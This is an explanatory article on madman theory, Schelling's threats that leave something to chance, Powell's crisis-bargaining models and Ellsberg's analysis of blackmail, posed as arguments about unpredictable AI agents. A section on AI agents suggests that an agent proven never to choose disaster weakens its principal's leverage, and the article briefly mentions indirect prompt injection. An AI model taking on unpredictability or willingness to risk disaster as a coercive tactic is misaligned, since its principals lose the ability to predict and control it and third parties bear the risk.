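# Madman theory and threats that leave something to chance as arguments for unpredictable AI agents

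## Threats, credibility and three kinds of unpredictability

Madman theory and the threat that leaves something to chance are two ideas from bargaining theory that became prominent in nuclear strategy during the Cold War. Both address the problem of making a threat credible when carrying it out would also ruin the threatener. Such a threat is a strong inducement if the other side believes it, but the other side has good reason not to. Madman theory holds that the threat can still work if the threatener seems irrational enough to carry it out. With a threat that leaves something to chance, the threatener creates a risk of disaster that it does not fully control, so it never has to choose disaster.

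The American economist Thomas Schelling set out much of the reasoning behind madman theory and threats that leave something to chance in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He treated most conflicts as bargaining. The two sides want different things, but both usually want to avoid some outcome, such as a war or a ruinous strike. A successful strike does not bankrupt the employer, and it may never even take place. Schelling saw strategy as mostly about the force that a side holds back.

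### Threats, promises and commitments

A threat is a rule for responding to what someone else does. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), in a paper on the Cuban missile crisis, add that the threatened action hurts the threatener as well as the target, which makes credibility a problem. Schelling used the word only for cases where the threatener would rather not act when the time comes. A householder who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, since he would want to call them anyway. He is making a threat if he says he will shoot, because he would rather not.

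People have to carry out a promise when it succeeds in influencing the other side, and a threat when it fails. In *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes, Slantchev (2014) argues that both are hard to believe because carrying them out is a burden that whoever made them will not want to take on when the time comes.

Deterrence means using a threat to keep someone from starting something, and compellence means using one to make them change or stop what they are already doing. A compellent threat needs a deadline, whereas a deterrent threat can stand indefinitely. Schelling proposed the term "compellence" in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his *Arms and Influence* (1966), because English had no good counterpart to deterrence. He illustrated the difference with cars. A driver who parks across a road deters others by staying put, since they would have to choose to hit him. To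 compel him to move, another driver must approach so fast that she can no longer stop, which leaves him with the last chance to avert the crash.

Both also need assurance, the target's confidence that the threatener will leave it alone if it gives way. Without it, the target gains nothing by complying. Assurance is harder to give in compellence, because a country that retreats a mile under pressure has to wonder whether a demand for a second mile will follow.

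Credibility is how likely the target thinks the threatener is to carry out the threat if defied. Words alone seldom produce much of it, since a bluffer would use the same words. A threatener can gain credibility through commitment, which means limiting one's own later choices so that others believe the threat or promise. Schelling's example is a man who wants a house that is worth $20,000 to him. He makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than the house is worth, so he is telling the truth when he says he will not pay more. The seller must take $16,000 or lose the sale, so the buyer gains from having made higher prices worse for himself.

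The trick can easily fail. Slantchev notes that a commitment must be both observable and irreversible, and Schelling saw that the seller might find the third party and pay them a modest sum to cancel the bet.

### The game of chicken

The standard model of such contests is the game of chicken. In *Common sense and nuclear warfare*, the philosopher Bertrand Russell described it as a sport in which two young men drive fast cars at each other along a straight road, and the first to swerve loses face. Russell compared it to what US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles called brinkmanship, in which each side raises a shared risk of disaster to make the other give way.

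Slantchev models an international crisis as a game with the same structure. The table applies his numbers to the two drivers, and each cell lists the first driver's payoff followed by the second driver's.

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **First driver goes straight** | 1, −1 | −5, −5 |

An equilibrium is a pair of choices that neither player would want to change alone. Chicken has two obvious equilibria, in which one driver goes straight and the other swerves. Each driver prefers the one where the other swerves, and the payoffs don't determine which one occurs. In a third equilibrium, both drivers choose at random and go straight one time in five. Against such an opponent, swerving brings an average of −0.2 (a loss of 1, one time in five). Going straight brings 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5, which is also −0.2, so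 neither driver can do better by changing. They crash in 4 per cent of games.

Slantchev then lets one player visibly remove the option of backing down before the game starts. The opponent must choose between −1 for backing down and −5 for holding out, and so backs down. The committed player gets 1, compared with an average of −0.2 from random play. In the driving version, one driver pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window in full view of the other.

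A New Statesman article on chicken as a Cold War metaphor mentions getting rid of the steering wheel and pretending to be drunk as two ways in which it might be rational to appear irrational. But they have opposite effects on how predictable the driver is. A driver without a steering wheel may be perfectly sane, and the other driver knows he can't swerve. If he seems drunk but can still steer, the other driver has to guess what he will do.

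If both drivers in a game of chicken throw away their steering wheels, they crash. Schelling imagined a similar problem between two people bargaining by post, each of whom can sign a binding final offer. Each may sign before the other's letter arrives, and then there is no deal. Slantchev points out that the advantage of committing first makes this worse, because each side hurries to commit.

### A dispute over a prize worth ten

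A simpler dispute, in which one side moves first, shows why a threat of certain disaster fails. A holds a prize worth 10 to whoever has it. B can leave it alone or try to take it. If B tries, A can either give way or carry out a threat that brings disaster on them both. Giving way is worth 0 to A, and disaster is worth −100 to each side.

| What happens | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| B leaves the prize alone | 10 | 0 |
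| B tries to take it and A gives way | 0 | 10 |
| B tries to take it and A carries out the threat | −100 | −100 |

Suppose A announces that any attempt on the prize will certainly lead to disaster. If B believed this, B would compare 0 with −100 and stay away. But B can work out what A will want to do once the attempt has happened. By then the prize is lost unless A acts, and acting does not save it. A's choice is between 0 and −100, and A will choose 0. B therefore expects to gain 10, tries to take the prize, and gets it. The threat has no credibility, and the reason has nothing to do with whether A has the means to carry it out. (Schelling analysed a dispute of this form with a prize worth 1 and losses that he left as X and Y. Dividing all the figures here by ten gives his case with both losses at 10.)

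A's threat is no more credible just because disaster would hurt B more than A. Suppose disaster gives B a payoff of −10,000 and A a payoff of −1. Once B has moved, A still prefers to back down and get 0. Schelling and Slantchev both reject the suggestion, made by game theorists in the 1950s, that a threat is plausible only when it would hurt the target more than the threatener. In Schelling's example, a guest threatens to blow his brains out over someone's new suit unless he gets the last slice of toast. He will get it if the host knows that he has arranged to have no choice, even though carrying out the threat would hurt him more than anyone else.

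A could do the equivalent of throwing away the steering wheel, for example by using machinery that launches a response without a human decision. This is difficult for most parties that make threats. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling doubted that the American government could stop the Soviets from expecting it to reconsider at the last moment. Total commitment also leads to the −100 outcome if B hasn't heard the threat or has already made a commitment of its own, or if A has misjudged what B wants.

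### Three things that people call unpredictability

People who recommend unpredictability in a dispute like this may mean hiding one's next move, announcing a risk whose outcome is random, or leaving the other side unsure whether one is rational.

One kind of unpredictability, familiar from games and sport, is hiding one's next move. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. One player wins a dollar from the other if the sides match, and loses a dollar if they differ. If the matching player shows heads 60 per cent of the time, an opponent who notices can show tails every time and win 20 cents a round on average. At exactly 50 per cent, the opponent has no pattern to exploit, and the matching player's average loss falls to zero. Choosing moves at random with fixed probabilities is called a mixed strategy. The matching player can publish the 50 per cent probability without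 harm, as long as each choice stays secret until the coins are shown.

Matching pennies is a game of pure conflict, where whatever one player wins the other loses. In a RAND Corporation paper of June 1959, which became the seventh chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling first contrasted such games with ones that mix conflict and common interest. In pure conflict, he wrote, randomizing keeps an adversary from deducing a player's choice or spotting a habit that gives it away. In mixed games, a player is often more concerned that the other side anticipate his behaviour correctly.

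The dispute over the prize is a game of this mixed sort, since both A and B want to avoid losing 100. A gains nothing by concealing how it would respond to an attempt on the prize, because it wants B to foresee a response that B would hate. Chicken has the same feature, which is why a driver who visibly commits does much better than one who plays at random.

Real conflicts can contain both sorts of game at once. Schelling gives the example of a limited war in which a country wants the enemy to understand exactly which limits it will respect, but within those limits sends out its aircraft at random times so that the enemy cannot lie in wait for them. Unpredictability would help the country's squadron commanders but undermine its diplomats' efforts to make the limits clear.

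Randomness has another use in mixed-interest games that doesn't involve concealment. Schelling remarked that one may toss a coin to keep an opponent guessing, but also to create something halfway between heads and tails. If the only weapon available is a grenade and tear gas would have been enough, threatening a small chance that the grenade will go off is in effect a smaller threat. A can make a threat that leaves something to chance by telling B that an attempt on the prize would start a process that A could not stop, with a stated chance of ending in disaster. B knows the odds at least roughly, but neither side knows the outcome. The final decision must be at least partly outside A's control. If A merely says that it might act, B will reason as before that A, given a free choice, will choose 0.

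Another kind of unpredictability leaves the other side unsure whether one is rational, and it requires no random event. B assumed that A prefers 0 to −100, but a person who is mad, fanatical or too angry to care may not. Schelling observed that a man at the door who threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. In a madman strategy, a person cultivates a reputation for irrationality or extreme aims so that others believe threats that would hurt him to carry out. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, in passages collected by the Hudson Institute, called the wider class of such tactics the "rationality of irrationality". He wrote that a reckless leader who was crazy, or who simulated madness realistically, would have an important edge in negotiation. Such a leader might be entirely consistent in private, because only the opponent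 needs to be uncertain.

The writer Jonathan Schell, quoted in a History News Network article on the history of the madman strategy, used the image of a cliff to distinguish it from threats that rely on chance. An opponent may fear that the threatener will slip on a banana peel at the brink, or that he is enough of a lunatic to go over deliberately. Schell said that President Richard Nixon, who used the phrase "madman theory", tried to create the second fear.

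The three differ in what happens if the opponent learns the truth. In matching pennies, a player loses the round if the opponent sees the coin in advance. If A has announced a genuine risk and B learns the exact odds, the threat still works as long as the odds are high enough to deter B. But if A has only been acting mad and B finds out, the threat no longer works, and B takes the prize.

### Why the question arises for AI agents

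An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and takes actions towards a goal. In bargaining or conflict, it acts as a delegate for a principal, the person or organization whose interests are at stake. Schelling described how human delegates can strengthen a principal's bargaining position. The principal can give the delegate instructions that are visibly hard to change, so that the other side sees no point in pressing for more. The delegate can also have its own motives for carrying out a threat. For example, an insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than the motorist it represents, because it has a reputation to protect in later cases.

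The principal of an AI agent will usually want to know beforehand what the agent will do. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines two degrees of such predictability. An AI is weakly predictable in a new situation if an observer can use its past behaviour to rule out at least one decision. This requires showing that some alternative is better by the AI's own standards under every internal model consistent with the evidence. The AI is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out every decision except one. Even weak predictability is valuable, because if the observer can rule out the unsafe decisions, that is a safety guarantee.

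That guarantee weakens A's position in the dispute over the prize. Suppose A hands the defence of the prize to an agent, and tests establish that the agent will never choose an outcome of −100 when 0 is available. A can now trust the agent not to cause a disaster on purpose. But if B has the same evidence, B knows that the agent won't carry out its threat, so an attempt on the prize will succeed.

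Security specialists also worry about exploitation, though usually of another kind. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that attackers can hijack an agent's planning through indirect prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in material the agent reads. It also asks developers to test agents for hostile interactions with other agents. B can take the prize without hidden instructions, simply by knowing what A's agent prefers and moving first.

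## How a threat of possible disaster works

Schelling developed the threat that leaves something to chance in chapters 7 and 8 of *The Strategy of Conflict*. In a dispute over a prize, A tells B that if B tries to take it, that will set off a process that might end in disaster. If the process ends harmlessly, B keeps the prize and A gets nothing.

### Why a small chance is enough

Call the chance of disaster p. B still gets 0 by leaving the prize alone. An attempt brings B 10 with probability 1 − p and −100 with probability p, so B does better to stay away when

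10(1 − p) − 100p < 0

The left side simplifies to 10 − 110p, which is negative when p is greater than 1/11, or about 9.1 per cent. If p is 10 per cent, for instance, an attempt is worth 9 − 10 = −1 to B on average.

Schelling writes the threshold as 1/(1 + X), where X is B's loss from disaster divided by the value of the prize. Here X is 10. If B's loss were 1,000 instead of 100, X would be 100 and a 1 per cent chance would be enough. Nuclear war would be so destructive that even a remote risk of it can outweigh most of what governments quarrel over.

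Schelling argues that A should keep its threat small because the threat may fail. A doesn't have to carry out a threat that works, however large it is, whereas someone who promises more than necessary has to deliver the excess. But a threat can fail because of the misjudgements and missed messages that make total commitment dangerous, or because B can't comply for some reason that A doesn't know about. A then has to live with whatever it threatened, so it is better off having threatened a 10 per cent chance of disaster than a certain one.

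### What the threat is worth to A

Suppose that 20 per cent of the opponents A might face will try to take the prize whatever A threatens. Suppose also that making the threat carries a 1 per cent chance of disaster even if B leaves the prize alone. Schelling's examples of this danger are a robber's gun that goes off before the victim can comply, and a watchdog that bites people who are not trespassing.

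With the accident risk, leaving the prize alone is worth 0.99 × 0 − 0.01 × 100 = −1 to B. If p is the total chance of disaster after an attempt, B stays away when 10 − 110p is less than −1, so the threshold for p rises to 11/110, or 10 per cent. A needs a bigger threat because B now faces some risk even if it complies.

Say that A sets p at 12 per cent to leave a margin. A's average payoff depends on which kind of opponent it meets:

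- Against the 80 per cent who stay away, A keeps the prize 99 times in 100 and suffers disaster once. This is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9.
- Against the 20 per cent who try anyway, A gets 0 if there is no disaster and −100 if there is. This is worth −0.12 × 100 = −12.

A's average payoff over both groups is 0.8 × 8.9 − 0.2 × 12 = 4.72. Without the threat, B would take the prize and A would get 0, so the threat is worth making.

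Suppose A could somehow make a threat of certain disaster believable. The same 80 per cent would stay away, but A would lose 100 every time one of the other 20 per cent made an attempt. A's average would be 0.8 × 8.9 − 0.2 × 100, or 7.12 − 20, which is −12.88, so A would do better to give the prize away.

The share of stubborn opponents, whom no threat deters, therefore limits how large a threat A can make and still benefit. If there were no accidents, threatening certain disaster would benefit A only if fewer than one opponent in eleven were stubborn. A threat set at the 9.1 per cent threshold would benefit A until stubborn opponents made up about 52 per cent.

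Accidents are harder for A to absorb. Let a stand for the accident rate, and suppose that A always sets p exactly at the threshold, where B is only just willing to stay away:

1. B is indifferent when 10 − 110p = −100a, so p = (10 + 100a)/110.
2. The 80 per cent who stay away are worth 0.8 × (10 − 110a) to A, which is 8 − 88a.
3. The 20 per cent who try anyway cost A 0.2 × 100p = 20p. Putting in the value of p from the first step gives 1.82 + 18.18a.
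4. A's average payoff is the difference, 6.18 − 106.18a.

This reaches zero when a is 6.18/106.18, or about 5.8 per cent. Above that rate, A does better to make no threat at all.

| Accident rate | Threshold for p | A's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.1% | 6.18 |
| 1% | 10.0% | 5.12 |
| 3% | 11.8% | 3.00 |
| 5% | 13.6% | 0.87 |
| 6% | 14.5% | −0.19 |

An extra percentage point of accident risk lowers A's expected payoff by about 1.06, while an extra point on p lowers it by only 0.2. The difference arises because most opponents comply, so A runs the accident risk far more often than it has to carry out the threat.

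Schelling thought that the accident rate would often rise with the size of the threat. For example, a dog more inclined to bite burglars may also be more inclined to bite the postman, which gives the owner another reason not to keep a fiercer dog than necessary. If the dog is equally likely to bite everyone, people are no safer if they stay off the property, so the threat doesn't deter anyone.

The advice to choose the smallest effective threat assumes, as the calculation above does, that every opponent is either like B or beyond deterrence. Schelling compared this to a world in which some burglars steal for money and the rest for fun. If opponents vary by degrees, a larger p will deter more of them. An opponent who values the prize at 15 would stay away only if p exceeded 16/115, or 13.9 per cent, so the 12 per cent threat would not work. A then has to weigh the benefit of deterring more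 opponents against the added risk of disaster with those who are not deterred.

### Why the chance must be outside A's control

Threatening a 12 per cent chance of disaster is no more credible than threatening certain disaster if A can call the process off after B has moved, because letting the risk run is worth −12 to A and stopping it is worth 0. The smaller threat helps because A is willing to set it up, but A still needs something that prevents it from cancelling the threat.

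Saying only that one "may" retaliate can even backfire. Schelling noted that if the opponent goes ahead and nothing happens, this confirms the opponent's suspicions. He was also wary of the popular advice to keep the enemy guessing, because leaving the enemy to guess at one's motives looks like a bluff. A government creates a real risk when it moves troops so close to a disputed country that even it can't be sure of avoiding a fight.

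The threatener can choose to start the process and may be able to end it, as long as the danger is real while it lasts. In one of Schelling's examples, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver. The driver presses the accelerator to the floor and threatens to kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The driver can slow down later, but at that speed he can't rule out a crash. The tactic works only if some speeds are dangerous but not certain to be fatal. If the car were safe below sixty miles an hour and certain to leave the road at sixty, the driver would never go that fast, and the hitchhiker would know it.

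Schelling imagined a purer case, a box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day, each time with a known probability of setting off total war. The owner shows the Soviet government that the box will keep running until the Soviets meet his demands, and that he can't stop it. He never has to decide to start a war, so it doesn't matter whether he would.

Governments in 1960 had no such box (machines that could serve the purpose came later), so Schelling looked for the random element in how governments and armies behave in a crisis. Some of it comes from accidents, such as mechanical failures and false alarms, which are more dangerous when forces are on alert and each side fears that the other will strike first. One government may also misread the other's intentions, or correctly see that the other has misread it. And two governments can commit themselves to positions that they cannot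 reconcile before either notices.

Subordinates and allies add to the uncertainty. An officer with delegated authority may decide differently than a president would have after consulting the cabinet, and a state may not be able to restrain an ally or a satellite in time. Even the leaders' own decisions may depend on who is in the room, which studies their staff have finished, and how forcefully someone argues. Secrecy and unsettled constitutional questions limit how much anyone can plan. A small military exchange can also become a large war as each side responds to the other's last step.

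Schelling pictured the brink in brinkmanship as a curved slope that gets steeper towards a chasm. Neither the people on it nor the onlookers know exactly how likely they are to slip. A person roped to an opponent can frighten him by moving down to where both might fall despite their best efforts, even if nobody believes that the person would jump.

### Raising the risk during a crisis

Schelling developed the argument in "The Manipulation of Risk", a chapter of *Arms and Influence*. He held that a crisis, by its nature, is never fully under its participants' control, and used the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as an example. Pauly and McDermott, political scientists at Brown University, describe how that crisis fits the theory. President John F. Kennedy's naval quarantine of Cuba meant that someone might open fire. An American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace by mistake, Soviet forces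 shot down another over Cuba without Moscow's permission, and there were several false warnings of missile attack. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was less willing than Kennedy to keep running the risk.

A government can't create a risk like this just by announcing it. Schelling remarked that nobody can usefully tell an enemy that he was 2 per cent ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7 per cent ready today. The government has to do something that makes everyone less sure they can keep control, such as sending more troops, introducing a new weapon or breaking a limit both sides have observed.

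On this view, a limited war serves to raise the risk of a general one. Strategists in the 1950s often described the American troops in Europe as a trip wire that would bring the United States into any war there. Schelling preferred to imagine a series of trip wires, each more likely to set off general war than the one before. A small force that is bound to lose can still deter an attack, because fighting it risks a much bigger war. Misjudging the enemy is also less dangerous than it would be with a threat of certain war. If a government threatens a one-in-twenty chance of all-out war and the enemy attacks anyway, the odds are still nineteen to one that the two sides will avoid it.

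Compellence needs the danger to begin before the other side complies. Schelling's example is two people in a rowing boat. If one threatens to tip the boat over and drown them both unless the other rows, the other won't believe him. But if he starts rocking the boat, the other has a reason to row.

Suppose that B holds the prize and A wants it back. A starts a process that carries a 1 per cent chance of disaster each week until B gives the prize up. Over ten weeks, the chance of disaster is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6 per cent, which is above the 9.1 per cent threshold. If B knew from the start that keeping the prize meant holding out for ten weeks, B would hand it over at once. But A faces the same risk. If B expects A to give up after three weeks, the total risk is only about 3 per cent, and B will wait.

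Schelling acknowledged this problem in a footnote. Unless the process is irreversible, the side that starts it still has to win a war of nerves. He said little about how such a contest would go when neither side knows how much risk the other will accept.

### Powell's contest of resolve

*Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD*, by the political scientist Robert Powell (1987), models a nuclear crisis as a bargaining game between players who lack full information about each other. MAD stands for mutually assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Powell's *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (2003) gives a version with a simple formula for resolve, the highest risk of disaster a side will run rather than give way.

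Let w be what a side gains by prevailing, s what it loses by giving way, and d what it loses in a disaster. Running a risk r in order to prevail is worth w(1 − r) − dr on average, and giving way is worth −s. The side will accept the risk as long as the first is at least as large as the second, so the largest risk it will accept is

R = (w + s)/(w + d)

In the dispute over the prize, w is 10, s is 0 and d is 100 for both A and B, so each has a resolve of 10/110, or 1/11. This is the same figure as before, because the threshold for deterring B is B's resolve. If A would also lose 5 in reputation by backing down, A's resolve would rise to 15/110, or 13.6 per cent. It would also rise if disaster hurt A less. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig, whose work Pauly and McDermott discuss, argues along these lines that states with superior nuclear arsenals are willing to run greater risks.

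In Powell's model, there is no crisis when both sides know who is more resolute. If A will accept a 13.6 per cent risk of disaster and B only 9.1, B knows that A will outlast it. B would run some risk before quitting and gain nothing, so it never starts a crisis. Crises happen when each side thinks it may well be the more resolute.

Powell describes the crisis as an auction in which the bids are risks. The danger rises as the crisis goes on, and each side decides how much risk to accept before quitting. If A would quit when the risk of disaster reached 3 per cent and B would quit at 2, B quits first and A wins. Both have then run a 2 per cent risk, the level set by the loser's bid.

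A sensible bid is much lower than a side's resolve. Powell works through a case in which each side thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10 per cent or less. A side whose own resolve is 10 per cent runs a risk of only about 1.5 per cent. It would accept the full 10 per cent if that made victory certain, but holding on a little longer only makes it somewhat more likely that the other side will quit first, and at some point that improvement is no longer worth the extra danger.

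The bids also depend on what each side believes about the other. A side bids higher if it is more resolute or is reputed to be, and lower if it thinks its opponent is tough. The risk of disaster is greatest when it is unclear which side is more resolute. In Powell's example, one side gradually raises its estimate of how tough the other is. The danger grows as that side becomes less sure that it is the more resolute one, then shrinks once it is fairly sure that the other side is.

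According to Powell, the economist Barry Nalebuff showed that a faster-moving crisis is no more dangerous in this kind of model, because both sides respond by dropping out sooner. The result depends on both sides knowing how quickly the danger is growing.

The more resolute side doesn't always win. Powell's *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (1988) found that a state with greater resolve may even be less likely to prevail, and may do worse on average. It concluded that describing brinkmanship simply as a contest of resolve is misleading. It also found that reducing misperception may make a crisis less stable. In the auction version, the more resolute side can lose because bids depend on reputation as well as actual resolve. A determined state that its opponent thinks is weak may quit before a less determined one that looks strong.

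These models leave out a lot. In the auction, the two sides can decide when to stop but can't speed up or slow down the danger, and what they stand to win or lose never changes. Powell acknowledged making both simplifications to keep the mathematics manageable. In a later model, he let a challenger use more military force, but doing so increased the risk. The challenger used less force when the defender was more likely to be the more resolute side.

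Powell also defended the theory against the objection that real leaders don't behave this way. The scholars Richard Betts and Marc Trachtenberg had taken brinkmanship to mean that leaders are eager to outbid each other in risk, whereas leaders in nuclear crises have usually been cautious. Powell replied that nobody in his model wants the risk. At each stage a leader chooses between giving in and holding on a little longer, and dislikes both. The low bids in his example support his reply, since a state may be willing to accept a 10 per cent risk for a certain victory and still stop at 1.5 per cent.

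### Does someone still have to choose war?

Pauly and McDermott think the theory has a more basic flaw. An accident in a crisis does not start a nuclear war by itself. Unless a country has built a machine that retaliates automatically, a leader still has to decide how to respond. In 1962, leaders did not control the U-2 that strayed, the other U-2 that Soviet forces shot down, or the false warnings, but they could still choose what to do next. If leaders are rational, and starting a nuclear war is irrational, they will choose not to start one.

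In the dispute, p is the chance of a dangerous incident multiplied by the chance that a leader responds by escalating to disaster. If the first is 40 per cent and the second is 30 per cent, p is 12 per cent and B stays away. But if B is sure that no leader on either side would escalate that far, the second chance is zero, so p is zero however many incidents there are. Pauly and McDermott note that Powell made a similar objection in 1985. He argued that a threat that leaves something to chance still depends on an irrational act, and that if the act is implausible, nothing is left to chance.

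Pauly and McDermott don't conclude that brinkmanship is impossible. They look for the missing chance in human psychology and identify three mechanisms:

- **Accidents.** A leader may overreact to an incident that nobody intended.
- **Self-control.** People differ in how well they manage anger, fear or humiliation, and they may not know beforehand how they will behave.
- **Control of others.** When subordinates or allies act on their own, the other side has to interpret what they did, and may wrongly see it as deliberate.

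On this view, an opponent has reason to worry even when a leader keeps full authority over the weapons, because neither the opponent nor the leader can be sure what the leader will do under extreme stress. Pauly and McDermott distinguish this from madman theory because the leader doesn't need a reputation for madness, since ordinary emotions are unpredictable enough.

Schelling's original argument can accommodate much of the criticism. He listed panic, madness and misunderstanding among the ways war might start, and wrote of the "intellectual and emotional" limits of officials during dangerous manoeuvres. His requirement that the risk be outside the threatener's control can also cover the threatener's own later behaviour. A leader who is calm when he sends troops forward does not control how he will react once some of them are dead. The criticism has more force against later models. Pauly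 and McDermott object that Powell treated the risk as something that grows by itself once a crisis begins, although leaders often act to create it and then have to decide how to respond.

But if the risk depends on a leader's state of mind, the threat is harder to use well, because the two sides can't both inspect the odds as they could with a roulette wheel. Whether B is deterred depends on B's estimate of p, while the danger to A depends on its true value. If B thinks the chance is 2 per cent when it is really 12, B will try to take the prize. A then gets −12 on average, compared with 0 if it had made no threat.

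### Do wars begin by accident?

Another criticism is historical. At the end of the Cold War, the historian Trachtenberg argued that the idea of inadvertent war rested to an extraordinary degree on one case, the outbreak of the First World War. He found little evidence for the familiar story that mobilization plans swept the statesmen of 1914 into a war they could no longer stop. The introduction to *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Hymans, Pauly and colleagues, 2023), a roundtable on Pauly and McDermott's article, summarizes his conclusion that the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, did not lose control of events in July 1914. After weeks of stressful negotiation, he gave up trying to keep the peace and let events take their course.

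Hymans and colleagues note that other scholars dispute this reading. Even if Trachtenberg is right, his account weakens the theory less than it first seems to. A chancellor who gives up after weeks of strain has made a choice, but his opponents, and perhaps he himself, could not have predicted it at the start. A government deciding in early July whether to press its demands would still have had to allow for that possibility. The history does count against the view that war can come without leaders being responsible for it. Trachtenberg worried that talk of impersonal forces gives politicians an excuse, when expecting to be held responsible helps make them careful.

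Trachtenberg's work on Cuba gives Schelling more support. Powell reports Trachtenberg's conclusion that leading officials in 1962 believed nuclear war could start without either side deliberately choosing it. They were willing to accept some risk of it, and deliberately used that risk to influence Soviet actions. This is good evidence that leaders have thought as the theory describes, though it doesn't establish how large the risk was.

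Schelling offered no systematic evidence that events could get out of control in the way he described. Powell credits later researchers, including Bruce Blair and Scott Sagan, with doing much to fill this gap by studying accidents and the command of nuclear forces. Their work on how dangerous incidents arise supports the first of the two numbers that make up p. The second, the chance that a leader would respond with nuclear war, remains a guess because no crisis between nuclear powers has ended that way. A run of safe outcomes isn't much reassurance either, since, as Schelling pointed out, someone who survives a round of Russian roulette has little reason to think the game is safe.

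In the roundtable, the political scientist Joshua Rovner suggested that such threats may make little difference, neither giving the threatener any leverage nor causing escalation. Janice Gross Stein, another contributor, pointed to the war in Ukraine. As Hymans and colleagues summarize her essay, the United States neither answered President Vladimir Putin's nuclear threats in kind nor gave in to them. It warned that if Russia used a tactical nuclear weapon, it would meet a severe conventional response. American officials made this response explicit in the hope of preventing a spiral of escalation, which was close to the opposite of leaving something to chance. In their reply, Pauly and McDermott accepted that this restraint seemed to have made each side's expectations somewhat more stable. They were unsure whether Russia had been bad at brinkmanship, whether pragmatists were better at the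 game of chicken than people had thought, or whether everyone had simply been lucky.

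## How seeming irrational makes a threat believable

A madman strategy works by making B unsure whether A is sane or mad. If A would give way when sane but carry out the threat when mad, the chance that A is mad affects B's decision just as the chance of disaster does in a threat that leaves something to chance. If B puts that chance above 1/11, B does better on average by not trying for the prize.

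In Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, a chemist supplies London anarchists with nitroglycerin. The police know who he is but leave him alone because he carries explosive in his clothes and they think he would set it off. He explains that the explosive would not protect him if they didn't believe he was willing to use it. Schelling mentioned him in *Arms and Influence* to show that looking rational and in control does not always help. Isegoria's blog post *Nations have been known to bluff* excerpts the passage.

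For A, the two kinds of threat differ most when they fail. Suppose again that 80 per cent of opponents stay away and 20 per cent try to take the prize whatever A does, and ignore accidents. If A has set up a real 12 per cent risk of disaster, its average payoff is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 12 = 5.6. If A is sane and has only convinced its opponents that it may be mad, its average payoff is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, because it gives way to anyone who defies it and gets 0.

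Pretending to be irrational is safer for A than creating a real risk, but one defiant opponent can end the bluff. If B defies A and nothing happens, B learns that A is sane, whereas a real risk would be just as dangerous the next time.

### Ellsberg's lectures on blackmail

In March 1959 Daniel Ellsberg, the economist who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, gave a series of public lectures in Boston called "The Art of Coercion". McManus (2019), in *Revisiting the Madman Theory*, describes one of them, "The Political Uses of Madness", as the first and most complete statement of madman theory.

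In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a reprint of another of the lectures, Ellsberg (1968) treated blackmail and deterrence as two names for influencing someone's choice by threats. He modeled this as a game in which the victim can resist or comply and the threatener can accept or punish. The table shows the dispute over the prize as this game, with A as the threatener. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's.

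| | A accepts | A punishes |
|---|---|---|
| **B complies** | 10, 0 | −100, −100 |
| **B resists** | 0, 10 | −100, −100 |

A is better off accepting whatever B does, so its threat to punish B is inherently implausible, a problem Ellsberg saw in most threats. The table also includes an outcome that the earlier version of the dispute left out, in which B complies and A punishes it anyway, something only a mad A might do.

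In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, Ellsberg (1960) called the probability at which a side is indifferent between its two options its "critical risk". B's critical risk is 1/11. A can get B to comply by raising B's estimate of the danger above that figure. A can also lower the figure by asking for less. If A offers B half the prize, complying is worth 5 to B and resisting is worth 10 − 110p, where p is the probability that A carries out the threat. B's critical risk then falls to 5/110, or 4.5 per cent.

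Some victims have a critical risk close to zero. InvestSMART's *The art of blackmail* (2013), a column by the economist Tim Harford, describes a robbery from December 1958, three months before the lectures. An elderly woman put a glass of clear liquid on a bank counter and passed the teller a note saying that the liquid was acid and that she would throw it unless he gave her money. Throwing acid would only have earned her a longer prison sentence, so the teller could have reasoned that it was safe to refuse, but he filled a bag with cash. When police arrested her at a second robbery, the glass turned out to contain tap water.

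It made sense for the teller to hand over the money because it wasn't his. Suppose handing it over was a loss of 1 to him and having acid thrown in his face a loss of 1,000. His critical risk, the probability of an attack above which he does better to comply, was then one in a thousand. A grandmother who holds up a bank has already shown poor enough judgement to make the risk seem higher than that. Harford notes that banks responded with locks and alarms that staff could not override, so a robber had nothing to gain by frightening a teller who couldn't comply.

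Ellsberg listed four ways for a threatener to make a threat plausible enough:

1. He can bind himself irrevocably, like the driver who throws away the steering wheel.
2. He can put up a forfeit that he will lose if he doesn't punish, like the house buyer's $5,000 bet. In the dispute over the prize, A's forfeit would have to exceed 100, because A would rather pay a smaller one than bring on disaster.
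3. He can make the victim unsure what would be rational for him. B has assumed that giving way is worth 0 to A, but perhaps losing the prize would bring down A's government and A's leaders would do anything to prevent that. If B sees a 12 per cent chance that A is so desperate, B will stay away without ever doubting A's sanity.
4. He can appear to be irrational or, as Ellsberg said of Hitler, actually be irrational.

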